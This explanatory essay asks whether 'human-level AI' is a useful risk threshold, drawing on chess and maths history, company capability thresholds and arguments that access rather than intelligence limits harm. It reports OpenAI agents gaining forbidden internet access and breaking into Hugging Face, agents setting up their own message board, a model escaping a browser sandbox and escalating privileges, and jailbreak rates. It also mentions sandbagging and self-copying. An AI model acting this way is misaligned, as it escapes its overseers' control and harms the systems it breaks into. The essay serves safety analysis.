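Mathematics is a better current test, because people do compete at it and because language models crossed the human range after AI Impacts made its lists. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 92 percent on a set of grade-school word problems. On the AMC 10, an American contest for students up to tenth grade, it scored 30 points out of 150, which is less than the 37.5 given for a blank answer sheet.

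In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

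Olympiad contestants are teenagers working on problems with known answers. A harder test is to solve a problem that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relates that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

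AI went from solving grade-school problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in less than four years, under a tenth of the time that chess took. That was still much slower than the month Yudkowsky had imagined. The blogger Scott Alexander once illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The real proof came 44 months after GPT-4, and AI companies released many intermediate models in between.

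Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In 2025 he wrote that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the crossing had still taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached even the village idiot's level only with models from 2024. Five years is short compared with 75, but it is sixty times as long as a month, and people can do much in that time that they couldn't do in a month.

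Calendar time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. AI Impacts wants to know how much work it takes to cross the human range, but its histories measure the crossing in years, and the amount of work done per year has changed enormously. Small teams wrote the early chess and draughts programs on computers far weaker than a modern phone. The recent progress in mathematics came while companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A fast crossing could mean that the human range is narrow, or just that developers did a lot of work in a short time.

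Language models may have slowed down within the range of human ability because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. This text gets them to roughly ordinary human performance quickly, but there are far fewer examples of brilliant work and none of work beyond the best human's. If so, a system that learned in some other way might cross the range faster.

### How much warning parity gives

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous only when AI has it at the level of a top expert. The warning time is then how long AI takes to go from matching an ordinary person to matching the expert. This would be decades if progress followed the pattern of chess, but three or four years if it followed that of mathematics. Three or four years might be enough for a law or a treaty if work on it started at once. If AI took only a month, parity would be useless as a warning, and any precautions would have to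 be in place before AI reached it.

The recent crossings are probably the better guide, because the systems that crossed quickly in image recognition and mathematics learned from data, as today's leading models do. Programmers built the chess and draughts programs largely by hand. There are only two fast cases, and one has a doubtful human baseline. But a government would be taking a large risk if it planned on having thirty years because Go took that long.

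A few years can also be too short for competitors to catch up. In one of Bostrom's examples, the leading project takes twelve months to go from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The rival reaches human level in month six and the crossover in month fifteen, three months after the leader has finished. Both projects have human-level AI for the last six months of the leader's climb, so anyone comparing them by that standard would call the race close.

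People who accept the rest of MIRI's argument disagree about how much a few years with near-human AI would help. In the LessWrong comments on *The problem*, one reader guessed that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Developers could study the systems and perhaps use them for safety research while people could still correct them. Another commenter thought nobody could model that period with much confidence, and asked whether the effort would be better spent on getting a pause. The first reader's guess shows why the width of the human range matters even to people who think the real danger is far above it.

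### Whether there is a single scale

This argument assumes that it makes sense to place minds on a single scale. A person can be better than her brother at composing music and worse at writing novels, and it isn't obvious which of them is smarter. Comparing AI with humans is even harder because AI's abilities are so uneven. AI Impacts concedes that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds.

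Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page of their book's supplement. They agree that intelligence consists of many skills, but say that the skills overlap substantially. If one sibling is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, they argue, it is silly to insist that the two are equal. Their argument doesn't require exact scores for ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies, only that AI is getting better at an ever-wider range of skills and will eventually surpass people at ones of immense practical importance.

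If a machine beats everyone at nearly everything, it is ahead on any reasonable way of combining the skills. That is a good answer to someone who denies that AI could ever be smarter than people. But it only ranks the machine above people, and the claim that the human range is small is about distances. We can know that a chimp, an average person and Einstein come in that order without knowing how large the gaps between them are.

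The gaps between people also depend heavily on the skill. In the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one participant puts the distance from the median person to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at 10 to 1,000 times the distance from a dumb person to the median. Another suspects that people differ much more at specifically human activities, such as programming or writing fiction, than at things animals also do, such as finding a way through a maze. Both are informal guesses, but they suggest that the chart is of limited use for forecasting a particular skill. Many AI benchmark scores do rise together, but AI has taken anywhere from a few years to half a century to go from mediocre to expert, depending on the skill. Tracking AI's hacking ability would therefore be a better way to predict how soon it will go from mediocre to expert at hacking than measuring the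 distance between a village idiot and Einstein.

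## The case for watching particular capabilities instead

An AI system that can break into hospital computers is dangerous even if it can't write a decent novel. Because of examples like this, some people see "human level" as only a proxy for the abilities that cause harm. The proxy was good enough when all those abilities were decades away, but it becomes less useful as AI improves, because one dangerous ability may arrive years before another and a single date for "human level" hides that gap. These people would rather ask what an attacker, or the AI itself, would need to be able to do to cause severe harm, and test for that.

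Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, recommended in 2023 that people discussing AI risk talk about capabilities rather than intelligence. The word "intelligence" makes many people think of consciousness or emotion, which a machine doesn't need to overpower anyone. It also lets skeptics dismiss an impressive result by saying the machine lacks "real understanding". And people tend to associate intelligence with being good at mathematics rather than politics, although skill at manipulating people is probably more dangerous in a machine.

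Even if the danger comes from separate abilities, developers can't simply leave out all the dangerous ones, because some are by-products. A model that learns to predict what people write, and to be useful to them, also learns a lot about what people believe and want, and that knowledge helps with deception. Krakovna expects many such abilities to rise together as models grow. The more closely they do, the less there is to gain from watching each one separately.

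The human average looks like an especially poor threshold on this view. An AI that scores an IQ of 95 on a puzzle test outscores 37 percent of people, one that scores 100 outscores half, and one that scores 107 outscores 68 percent. It is hard to think of any harm that becomes possible when an AI's score rises from 95 to 100.

### Winning without the human skills

Chess shows how a machine can succeed at a task without all the skills people need for it. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Holden Karnofsky, 2021) gives a simplified account of how Deep Blue played. The program went through the legal moves, worked out the board each would produce, and scored that board by rules that programmers had written. Capturing the opponent's queen might be worth 9 points. It also followed long chains of moves and replies. Grandmasters can examine far fewer positions, so they rely on a feel for which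 ones are promising. They were very likely still better at that than Deep Blue when it beat Kasparov, but its advantage in search made up for its weaker judgment.

Go programs that could beat the best players in ordinary games turned out to have a blind spot involving loops of stones. Once people knew about it, players of only intermediate strength could exploit it to win. Anyone listing the skills needed to beat a Go champion would probably have included seeing that a loop is about to close.

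The general argument goes like this:

1. People do a task by using a certain set of skills.
2. Whether the task succeeds depends on the result, not on which skills produced it.
3. AI's abilities improve at different rates, so a system that is still weak at some of those skills may be far beyond people in speed, memory or breadth of knowledge.
4. If its strengths make up for its weaknesses, it can do the task while remaining worse than people at some of the skills they use.
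5. So a weakness in AI is reassuring only if the harm requires that particular skill and nothing else can replace it.

Step 4 needs the most support, because some weaknesses are much easier to make up for than others. Suppose an experienced researcher picks ideas that work one time in three, while an AI picks ideas that work one time in a hundred. If the AI can try a thousand ideas, it will find about ten good ones. But this works only if trying an idea takes little time and money and a failure is easy to recognize. Chess meets both conditions, since a program can check the consequences of a move without playing it. Much of hacking does too, because an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the software and see whether it works. Developing a drug or winning an election doesn't, so an AI would find it harder to make up for poor judgment there by trying many ideas.

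The blind spot in the Go programs also suggests that a missing skill can matter once an opponent looks for it, as people resisting a dangerous AI certainly would. But people found the weakness in the Go programs only after those programs had beaten the champions. Go players can lose a game and then study it, and people resisting a dangerous AI might not get that chance.

### Automating science without matching people at everything

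Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what kind of AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He decided that an AI able to do essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology would be enough, even if it wasn't AGI. He calls this PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement".

PASTA could be one system or a collection. In Karnofsky's sketch, developers train some AIs to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs to divide up the work. The judgments then help train AIs that write better papers. Eventually the collection can do everything in research that used to need a person, even if no single AI can. Such AIs could then start a feedback loop like Good's by finding cheaper ways to make more of themselves.

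He sees danger in the technology this would produce, such as new biological weapons, and in the goals the systems might develop. Suppose developers reward an AI for advancing technology, and gaining control of more electricity tends to lead to rewards. The AI might then start to pursue electricity for its own sake. While it is weak, the two goals lead to much the same behavior, so its developers may not notice the difference until it is powerful.

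PASTA is narrower than AGI, but it still has to cover all of research, and one missing part could hold back the rest. Karnofsky himself raises this problem in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he considers what happens if AI can automate only 99 percent of what science needs. The AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get a regulator's approval.

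The effect depends on how much time the remaining work takes. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

where p is measured in time. Automating 90 percent makes research 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast, which would still be explosive. But one task in a hundred can take up half the calendar, as a long clinical trial might. In that case p is only 0.5, and automating the other 99 tasks merely doubles the pace.

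Karnofsky accepts most of this but replies that only a small part of the economy needs extreme automation: computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and perhaps space probes. Together, he says, these could supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of themselves. He admits that he hasn't shown in detail how AI would get past the bottlenecks. His list also includes a lot of mining and manufacturing, where physical work is slow, so it isn't obvious that the smaller target is easier.

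### Which harms need human parity

Matching the average adult on an IQ-style test is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI takeover, misuse or economic upheaval. An average adult can't build a biological weapon or run a government, and an AI that could do either might still be bad at matrix puzzles. The answer is less clear-cut for the much more demanding standard of matching experts at nearly all cognitive work.

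A takeover doesn't require that kind of parity. An AI trying to seize power might need to hack, acquire money and computers, hide its plans and manipulate people, but it wouldn't need to be a good composer or art historian. It would need to remember its plans between sessions, and ordinary software built around the model might make that possible. An AI that could carry out cyberattacks by itself might already have enough leverage to make threats. Parity isn't sufficient either. A machine equal to one expert in every respect could no more overthrow a state than that expert could, and it would also need a reason to try. Many fast copies would be much more worrying, but much of the danger would then come from their speed and number.

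Misuse requires even less, because a person who wants to cause harm usually has some of the skills already, and an AI can be dangerous by supplying one that is missing. An AI that matched experts at nearly everything would have the necessary skills, since those experts include virologists and hackers. Whether anyone then came to harm would depend on who could use the system, what it refused to do and what else the attacker needed.

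Parity comes closer to being sufficient for economic upheaval than for any other harm. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work as well as the people now doing it and for less money, employers would have a strong reason to replace them. But parity isn't necessary. AI that could do only 80 percent of jobs, or all office work but no physical work, would fall well short of matching people and could still put millions of them out of work.

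### How companies use capability thresholds

The leading AI companies have largely adopted this view in their safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, 11 other companies have followed, and the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements the 12 policies share. A company describes an ability that would pose a severe risk, tests its models for that ability, and adds safeguards if a model has it.

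OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas of capability, with two thresholds in each:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with no human involved |
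| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of exploitable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must not release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

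These thresholds still compare AI with humans, but the comparisons have become much more specific. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for AI that could replace the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic estimates that there are only hundreds of such people. Another threshold is for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. This second threshold describes human parity on a specific job and is close to the standard that Good's argument depends on. People who believe in a turning point and people who prefer to watch particular capabilities can therefore agree on it, even if they disagree about whether to call it "human level".

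Companies use a mix of tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sorts these tests by how directly they measure the danger. The least demanding method is to compare a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, it probably isn't a greater biological risk. A more demanding method is to ask experts what usually stops an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and test whether the model can remove that obstacle. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the attack. Evaluators might give beginners a harmless version of the task, let only some of them use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds.

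The simulation fits the substitution argument best. Testing for an obstacle works only if the experts have identified one that is unavoidable, and a model might find a way around it that they hadn't considered. A simulation measures whether people succeed by any method. But it is slow and expensive, so companies tend to rely on the cheaper methods until a model gets close to a threshold.

OpenAI went through the whole procedure in 2026 with its model Astra (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the questions or answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a well-defended browser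 and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath, and it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model. Because about one in 12 still got through, OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse and monitors what the model does.

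A statement that Astra was above human level would not have led to any of this. Because the threshold named the ability, OpenAI knew which tests to run and which functions to restrict for whom. But the procedure is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgment, since the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

Some capabilities are also much harder to define than hacking. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Anthropic has revised this definition more than once and concedes that it has been difficult to make workable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold,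 but based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Replacing "human level" with a named capability evidently doesn't always give people something they can measure.

A well-chosen threshold doesn't guarantee a strong response either. Anthropic's earlier policy barred it from training a model past a certain threshold without adequate safety measures. It has since dropped that pledge, partly because competitors might carry on regardless, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current policy keeps the thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

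### Abilities that nobody put on the list

A list of dangerous capabilities contains only those that somebody has thought of, and new abilities can appear unpredictably as models get better at predicting text. A general threshold such as human parity avoids this problem because it would trigger caution whichever ability turned out to be dangerous.

The companies' own revisions give the objection some support. Anthropic added AI research to its thresholds only in 2024, a year after its first policy. In the same update, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework and now handles it separately, as it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It also fully tracks a capability only if the capability is measurable. That requirement makes sense for a rule that people have to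 apply, but it can keep a dangerous ability off the main list because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

A developer can also list the right capability but fail to watch for it everywhere. Hacking was already on OpenAI's list when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It said that it would revise its framework and needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

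Defenders of capability thresholds can answer that the list of capabilities can change. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it is still learning to measure, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform on tests and to survive and copy itself without human help. Google DeepMind has added earlier warnings. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of its latest policy, describes "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic now has to argue that a model is safe, rather than just show that it failed a fixed set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that when a model gains a completely new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, experts consider what that ability might make possible, even if the model's general scores are unimpressive.

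The Forum recommends broad tests of knowledge and reasoning alongside the specialized ones, because they can pick up a jump in ability that the specialized tests miss. A high IQ-type score might show that something had changed, but people couldn't tell from it whether to lock down a biology model or disconnect a hacking agent from the internet. A company could use a general score to decide when to look harder and specialized tests to decide what to guard against, which seems better than relying on either alone.

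The combination can still miss a dangerous ability. The Forum warns that two models can do equally well on general tests while one is better at something narrow and dangerous. If nobody has thought to test for that ability, the first evidence may come from people using the model after its release.

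## The case that intelligence is not what limits harm

A model can pass every hacking test and still do no damage if nobody connects it to a network. Someone who understands exactly how an atomic bomb works can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Some people think these cases are typical, and that the harm AI can do depends less on its intelligence than on its access to resources such as money, materials, computers and people willing to help. If they are right, we can learn little about the danger from the date when AI matches humans, whether the standard is an IQ of 100 or the work of a top expert.

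The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think most of the limits on its effects in the world lie outside the AI itself.

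*AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) applies this argument to thresholds. Building the atomic bomb was a milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI has neither property. If a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, they think businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to change their plans. They also doubt the value of the Metaculus exam for human-machine parity, because doing well on exams doesn't even predict whether AI will replace professional workers.

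### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Unlike capability, which belongs to the system itself, power depends on the setting people build around the system. If a company installed one copy of a model in a chat window where staff ask about accounting rules, and gave another copy the password to the company's bank account, only the second could empty the account, even though both would get the same score on any IQ test.

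They think discussions of AGI often confuse what a system is able to do with what people allow it to do. Their example is a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, then adds ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, which a system can do only if somebody lets it.

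The fear of losing control of AI involves two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and then they use it against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere: giving a program only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because people would soon approve everything without looking, or lose out to competitors who skipped the approvals.

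The distinction between capability and power is useful, but some capabilities are ways of getting power. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they gained internet access that they weren't supposed to have. They did this during internal tests, which counts against the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better security would have stopped the agents, but how good the security has to be depends on how capable the agents are.

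AI could also gain power through persuasion, by talking people into giving it access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that people had nothing to lose in some existing tests of persuasion, and were asked to give up only something small in others, such as a £20 bonus. Such tests can't settle whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

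### Los Alamos and the factories

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, October 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a historical argument about bottlenecks. AI companies talk of building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Mukunda replies that the United States tried something similar at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and other famous physicists designed the atomic bomb. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

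That figure comes from the historian Alex Wellerstein. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost, millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Mainly enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63 percent |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21 percent |
| Special materials | Mostly raw uranium | 103 | 5 percent |
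| Los Alamos | Designing the bomb | 74 | 4 percent |
| Other research and development | | 70 | 4 percent |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | | 64 | 3 percent |

If a computer had done all the work of Los Alamos and the Manhattan Project's other research for free, the project would still have cost about 92 percent as much. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein thinks the need for more than scientists also explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its scientists weren't far behind in their understanding, but Germany never turned what they knew into an industrial program.

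Cost is an imperfect measure of importance, though. Los Alamos was cheap, but the bomb could not have been built without it, and designing the factories also took a lot of intelligence. Better ideas can also make scarce materials go further. After the first nuclear test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from one bomb into several bombs of a more efficient design. General Leslie Groves, who had authority over the project, refused because he wanted the first bomb ready as soon as possible.

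The other bottleneck Mukunda identifies is feedback. He thinks AI has done best in fields such as mathematics and coding because they have plenty of data, quick results and clear right answers. OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Curing cancer requires experiments on living things, which can take years to respond. A more intelligent researcher might choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

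Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison between games and driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, they argue, because the cars had to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that cars learned slowly because their software needed far more data than a person does, and future AI may need less. This is a good answer for driving, but it doesn't help much with a ten-year drug trial, where the delay comes from waiting to see how the drug affects patients' bodies.

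The obstacles that slow down a cure may not slow down an attack. For example, a poisoner doesn't have to show that a product is safe, as a drug company does. Hackers get quick feedback and don't need a factory. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, but an infectious virus replicates on its own once released. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that intelligence alone won't produce a nuclear weapon, but weak evidence that the same is true of cyberattacks.

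### What a high IQ does for people

Evidence on careers suggests that people with very high IQs have a smaller advantage over everyone else than they would if intelligence were the main source of power. In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007), the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined the results of many studies that tested people's intelligence and followed their later lives. The correlations below are on a scale from 0, where the test score doesn't help predict the outcome, to 1, where it predicts the outcome perfectly.

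| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation it accounts for | Expected percentile at IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31 percent | 87th |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 18 percent | 81st |
| Income | 0.20 | 4 percent | 66th |

The last column assumes every measure follows a bell curve. Someone with an IQ of 130 outscores about 98 percent of people on the test, but would be expected to out-earn only about 66 percent of them. Strenze found that parents' social position and school grades predicted success nearly as well as intelligence did.

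Grace uses rougher evidence to make the same point. She estimates, very roughly, that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She accepts that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. She knows of no reason to think that intelligence must eventually outweigh the others.

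Income is only a rough guide to power, since a senior civil servant may have far more influence than a dentist who earns twice as much. Population averages are also little help in understanding the few people at the top, who hold most of the power. Some of the correlation between test scores and income may come from family background, which affects both. And most clever people aren't trying to take over anything, so their salaries don't show what they could do if they tried.

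A more serious objection is that human IQs may vary too little to show what a much larger gap would do. No one between five and six and a half feet tall can see over a ten-foot wall, but someone eleven feet tall could. The studies compare people with IQs of 85, 100 and 130, and none of them includes anything as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimps.

Grace replies that people aren't so similar. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, while informal estimates of the gap between random moves and amateur play range from 400 to 2,800. The human range is therefore large compared with the distance below it, but the objection is about what happens above it. By 2020 the best chess program was 676 points ahead of the highest human rating ever, a third of the gap between the best and worst players. Under the Elo formula, a human with that record rating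 would get about 2 percent of the points against it.

A fairly small lead in skill can be decisive in chess, where both sides start with the same pieces, but outside chess the sides are usually unequal from the start. Humans currently own the factories, command the armies and control the electricity supply, and nobody knows how large a lead in intelligence an AI would need to overcome these advantages. Studies of human IQ can't settle that question, but they do give a reason to doubt that an AI slightly above human level would quickly become powerful merely because it was more intelligent.

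Some tasks may also have little room for improvement. In his July 2026 talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible for any mind. He and Kapoor expect that trained people are already close to the limit of how well elections and other political events can be forecast.

### A genius in the Stone Age

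Grace thinks a common argument about AI gets the source of human power wrong. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of ordinary intelligence. Fetching water could take up Alice's whole day, but Bob can buy drinks that come from overseas. Most of his advantage comes from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from trade, banks and communications that let huge numbers of people work together.

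Grace also argues that intelligence isn't an overwhelming advantage within a single society. Geniuses today live much like other people, because everyone can buy the same technology. Someone twice as smart as anyone else wouldn't have phones or medicines that were twice as good. They might earn a larger share of what society produces, but they would add almost nothing to the total. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance, worked on it.

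On this account, matching one person is the wrong threshold, because one person alone isn't very dangerous. Even an AI somewhat better than any individual couldn't be expected to build better weapons than a large organization could.

However, AI doesn't start from nothing as Alice did. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating with each other. She concedes that this may put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument about individual intelligence implies. Developers can also run many copies of a system and share what one copy learns with the rest. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a small scale when they set up their own message board.

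AI might still lack some of what people get from society. Some knowledge exists only in habits, apprenticeships and the layout of factories, so a model can't learn everything by reading. AI systems also can't vote or hold property in their own names, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Grace thinks these disadvantages could keep AI systems from accumulating power for quite a while, although an owner could remove one of the disadvantages by giving an AI control of a bank account.

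In 2022 she noted an exception to her argument that has since become important. If the hardest problem any mathematician can solve is at level nine, then all mathematicians together can't solve one at level ten. An AI that can solve it is only slightly better than the best individual, but it has surpassed all of humanity at that task. AI has now done this with the Navier-Stokes problem. Whether the exception applies to a dangerous task depends on how much of the task requires one good idea. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software is probably more like proving a theorem than building a plutonium factory.

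### How much access people have already given AI

Even if people can choose how much power to give AI, they may choose to give it a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to be careful, because systems that fail cost them money. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had the strongest safety record and did best commercially, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. Companies had less reason to be careful there, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

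The AI Futures Project thinks "AI as Normal Technology" pays too much attention to cautious institutions, and that the least cautious users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In a survey of US government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. When an update caused the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" that year, its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

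People can use AI widely without giving it power. A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still decides on the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. That figure is now old, and the AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure. A government official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in a single session. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because much of it is secret and it raises different problems. This is a large omission, since their argument is about whether people will give machines dangerous powers.

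Unreliability may hold back deployment for a while. Narayanan said in his July talk that an AI agent with a 70 percent success rate might complete the same 70 percent of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time. A company could safely automate some work with the first agent but not with the second, even though both get the same benchmark score. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Low reliability gives some protection against businesses handing over control too quickly, but less against hackers, who can fail many times and need only one attempt to succeed.

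### Defending the places where harm happens

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on the points where an attacker would have to act. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into giving away a password. The criminal might ask AI to research an employee and write a friendly email, and neither request is obviously malicious. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials.

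They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that nuclear nonproliferation has been at least somewhat enforceable because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous AI out of circulation would therefore need more and more control over research and publishing, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort.

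The same essay concedes to critics that attackers don't face the obstacles that slow AI's effects on the economy, where companies have to reorganize, retrain staff and deal with regulators. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted the argument that AI would affect jobs slowly, but not the relative calm about its dangers that accompanied it. The essay replies that these are separate arguments, and that its case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

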